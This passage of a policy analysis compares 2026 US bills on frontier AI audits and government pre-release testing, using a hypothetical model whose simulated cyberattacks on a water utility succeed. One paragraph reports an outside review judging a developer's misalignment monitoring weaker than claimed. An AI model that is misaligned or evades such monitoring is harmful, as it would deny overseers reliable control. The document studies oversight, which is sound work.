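The FRONTIER Act would override fewer laws, but the override would have no expiry date. States couldn't impose new requirements for developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report safety incidents, though state attorneys general could sue developers under the federal law. The California law on training data would probably remain in force, since it mostly covers other subjects.

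States would give up their own audit rules for a federal one that might never take effect. Developers would not have to hire a licensed auditor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take clients. An administration that disliked the law could keep the requirement from starting by licensing nobody, and Illinois couldn't enforce its own audit requirement in the meantime.

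None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte and Trahan had split the June draft into 11 bills so that different committees could handle them. The AI Security and Innovation Act was waiting for a floor vote. The FRONTIER Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the bills could be combined into one in time for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will expire.

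### How independent are private evaluators?

METR's work gives some idea of what a good private auditor could do. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still criticise it in public.

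The review also shows why auditors need to see confidential material. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The FRONTIER Act might not have made those examples public, because companies could redact details of how they prevent risks. But the Under Secretary could have read them and decided whether the company had redacted too much.

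METR's conclusion would be awkward to fit into the bill's standard. If a model is too weak to do much harm, its benefits may well outweigh its risks, and an auditor might have to pass a company whose monitoring is poor. The bill addresses this by requiring the auditor to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that a more capable model has changed the assessment, but the company may already be using the model by then.

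Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but some remaining staff will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

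The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors access to a company's staff, but it has no section protecting staff from retaliation. The June draft would protect employees who report violations to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. It doesn't mention auditors, and adding them would be a simple improvement.

Under both texts, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do under the White House Accord. An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act also gives it a reason to be strict, because the auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The June draft lacked that exception, so an auditor could have lost its licence over a danger it had warned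 about. Both texts also shield auditors from almost all lawsuits, which may be necessary to attract firms but removes another reason to be thorough.

Auditors with no ties to the AI industry may also be hard to find. The Decoder reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says these donors want more accountability. That is plausible, but if a group with such funding applied for a licence, an official would have to decide whether it was independent.

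The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so that auditors couldn't win more work by pleasing a particular company. But developers would choose whether to join and pay the fees, and those with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. Congress could combine this proposal with the FRONTIER Act by having a clearinghouse assign the auditors that the act would require the largest developers to hire.

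## Bills to require government testing before release

Several proposals in Congress would have government staff, rather than private auditors, test frontier models before release. Some would only require developers to give the testers access. Others would also let officials or a court keep a dangerous model off the market. Neither house had passed any of them by early December 2026.

The idea dates back to at least 2024, when Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office for frontier models, according to Senator Hassan's office. They wanted to put it in the Commerce Department, which already housed the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

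### Compelled access through the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the clearest example of a proposal to force developers to give the government access to their models. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and provide whatever the programme needs, which could include the code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

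In the water utility case, the department could run the model without safeguards, put defenders on the simulated network and attack the filters. It would then send the company a report on the risks. As in the disclosure model, the bill punishes a company for hiding a bad result. But it sets no standard that a model has to meet, so the company could ignore the report and release the model on schedule.

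However, the bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define taking part. The department could argue that a company hasn't taken part until the tests are over, and an official who disliked a company could delay its model's release by testing slowly.

The definition of a developer could also cause trouble, because it includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model. A university group that retrained a very large open model could face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. If a smaller model proved dangerous, the Energy Secretary could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. On the other hand, the duties begin when a developer takes steps to start training, so the department could ask to see a model months before its release, the stage at which many of the incidents of 2026 happened.

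Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, drawing on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach is a reasonable answer to the objection that the science is immature, because officials would gather evidence before anyone wrote a safety standard. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. Its sponsors might agree, but that growth would need another act of Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that worries about human extinction, is enthusiastic about the bill and finds only small faults.

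### Testing by the National Security Agency

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would have the NSA test models before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. The bill would also create an AI Risk Board inside NIST.

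Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines frontier models by what they can do, covering those that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so. It would cover a small but dangerous model, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not. But a company would have to know what its model can do before it knew whether the law applied. Cautious companies might submit every model, and the NSA would have to sort through them.

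On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board and required 45 days' access to models. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill's failure is therefore little evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

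In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would review each covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension.

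A company generally couldn't release the model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. Although the bill calls them recommendations, they would give the NSA something close to the power to block a release.

### Who has to go to court

The most powerful senators working on AI in 2026 discussed a "duty of care" but never published a bill. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes this as a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*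 (2026).

The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges". The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

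A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

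The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk", but would let the Commerce Secretary act first and leave the company to sue. A ban imposed this way may do most of its damage before a judge hears the case, as Anthropic learned from the export controls in June. But if the government has to persuade a judge first, the company may release the model while the case is still in court.

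In the water utility case, government lawyers would have three weeks to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Their evidence would be that the model's attacks succeeded six times in ten against an undefended, simulated network. They would probably lose, even if the testers were right to worry. Anthropic's standard might stop a model that was already helping attackers, but it seems too strict for a review meant to find dangers before anyone uses the model.

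Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, would rely more on standards. Her October framework would have NIST write safety standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check before release that developers met the standards, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to give testers the access they need. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) adds that the framework leaves enforcement for later negotiation, though an aide said it could include civil or criminal penalties. The framework is tougher than a bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year, which would write CAISI into law with voluntary standards.

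| Proposal | Who tests | How long | What triggers review | Who can block | Burden of proof | If the government is late | CAISI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy Department | No limit | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Nobody, if the company takes part | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | No deadline to miss | None |
| Warner's bills | NSA (July bill) | At least 21 days (July); 45 days (September) | Dangerous abilities (July) | Fines for not sharing the model (July) | – | – | NIST would house a separate risk board (July) |
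| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Disputed; possibly government auditors | Undecided | Most advanced abilities | Government, subject to court challenge | Company must show reasonable care | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside experts | Continuous | Risk of catastrophic harm | Undecided | Company must pass an audit | Undecided | Could help NIST write standards |
| Gottheimer-Lawler | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | First release or substantial modification | NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | Company must carry out recommendations | Company may release | Could help Commerce write rules |
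| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | – | – | A court | Government must show imminent catastrophic risk | Release continues unless a court stops it | – |

None of these proposals clearly gives CAISI the power to block a model. The NSA has hackers and security clearances, and the Energy Department has weapons scientists, so choosing them makes practical sense. Leaving enforcement to them might also help CAISI stay on friendly terms with developers. A company facing a mandatory NSA review might want CAISI's voluntary tests more, as a rehearsal. But it would want to be sure CAISI wouldn't pass the results to the NSA, and CAISI's current agreements let staff from other agencies take part in its tests.

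### One model under the Gottheimer-Lawler timetable

Suppose the company in the water utility case gives the NSA access on 1 March and hopes to launch on 22 March. The NSA has until 31 March, so the launch may slip by nine days even if nothing goes wrong.

The NSA might finish its review on 31 March and recommend stronger filters, which the company then spends two weeks training, until 14 April. The Commerce Department would have to specify in its rules whether new filters count as a substantial modification. If they do, another 30-day review could delay the launch until 14 May. It would be sensible to give the NSA a faster process for checking changes it recommends, because otherwise companies would have a reason to resist making them.

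If the NSA needs more time, it can extend the review to 30 April. If it still hasn't finished by then, the company can release the model, even though the NSA already knows about the six-in-ten result. This rule stops the NSA from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the reviewing agency do.

The deadline also gives both sides bad incentives. A company might answer the NSA's questions slowly and wait for the time to run out. American merger law addresses this problem by pausing the deadline until companies supply the extra documents that officials request, and the Commerce Department could do the same until a company provides any missing access. The NSA might send broad and hasty recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing its chance. A right to appeal would help if someone could decide the appeal quickly.

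### Whether the testers could keep up

In September 2026 Anthropic released two major models and OpenAI released three, all within about three weeks. If each had needed a 30-day review before release, all five reviews would have overlapped for more than a week. CAISI's regular budget would pay for about 29 technical staff, or roughly six per model if nobody tested Chinese models or wrote standards. Google, Meta and xAI would also have models to submit.

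The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but its total size is secret and a poor guide to how many people could test AI models. Its specialists break into computer systems and would need help from other agencies to judge biological risks. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. Government testers do have an advantage in clearances, but they may lack capacity too. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News, and Cantwell's continuous testing would need more staff than a single review before release.

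At CAISI's present size, a review like Gottheimer's could easily delay a release for 60 days and still not finish the test. That would set developers back while giving the public little protection. Congress could reduce the load by letting testers clear minor updates in a day or two, but a small office would still struggle in a month like September. If Congress wants mandatory testing, it needs to pay for the testers before the deadlines start.

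### Delay and competition with China

The obvious drawback of mandatory review is delay. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time. The delay may also keep a useful model from people who defend computer networks. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, so a company would have to be in the programme even to give water utilities early access. A bill with a waiting period should let selected defenders have the model sooner, as President Trump's voluntary review does.

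AI companies can't easily call 30 days intolerable when their own leaders want to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He and Altman also committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But OpenAI objected in June to limited launches at the government's request becoming normal, so a company that supports slowing down may not support official review.

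David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies were free to slow down and shouldn't pretend to need anyone's permission. He also rejected a system of regulatory approval that would override product liability, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Sacks is right that OpenAI can delay its own model. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a law would make every American developer wait.

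Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House was already warning that regulation could harm American competition with China when the senators launched their bill. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind the American frontier. A two-month review before release could cut the lead in released models to about six months, if Chinese companies didn't wait too. The loss wouldn't grow with every new model, because developers could keep working during the review and use the finished model themselves. A queue at the NSA that grew longer each year would do much more harm.

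### Open weights, secrecy and political misuse

Review before release matters most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could work for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one on thousands of strangers' computers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats an open-source release as deployment, so the developer would have to take part in testing before release. The bill would also apply to Chinese developers serving the American market, although the Energy Department would have trouble collecting fines from them.

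Secrecy is harder to avoid when the NSA does the testing. Classified tests can use knowledge about weapons that CAISI couldn't put in a public report, but outsiders can't tell whether a classified review was careful. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would send a report to the developer and an annual plan to Congress, but it wouldn't have to publish a model's test results. The bill has no firewall and no rules for protecting the weights that companies hand over. Foreign spies would want to steal a government copy of a frontier model, so a company might reasonably insist that testers use the model on the company's computers.

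As part of Gottheimer's answer to the secrecy problem, his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (June 2026) argued that developers must share dangerous models with relevant operators of critical infrastructure as well as the government. The water utility could then prepare even if the public never saw the six-in-ten result.

The NSA's director answers to the president, so an administration in a dispute with a developer could also press the agency for recommendations that the developer couldn't meet. Congress could limit the recommendations to the dangers listed in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill and require the NSA to show its evidence to the company and a judge. Anthropic's draft offers more protection because a court has to agree before the government can block anything. A quick court hearing with a lower standard than "imminent" catastrophe would keep much of that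 protection and still let testers act on a serious finding.

### Prospects in the Congress of 2027

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in September that Congress certainly could not pass an AI bill before the midterm elections and probably could not in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a much better chance of becoming a bill. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Cruz blocked Warner's bill but told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could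 find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

The president is a bigger obstacle. In September Trump said existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In December lawmakers were trying to attach restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which a president has more reason to sign. Supporters of mandatory testing could try the same next year.

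Democrats also have to agree among themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether it should override state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. That might please Democratic states but make Republican votes harder to win. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Gottheimer has suggested starting with national security and critical infrastructure, where a narrow testing bill would probably have its best chance.
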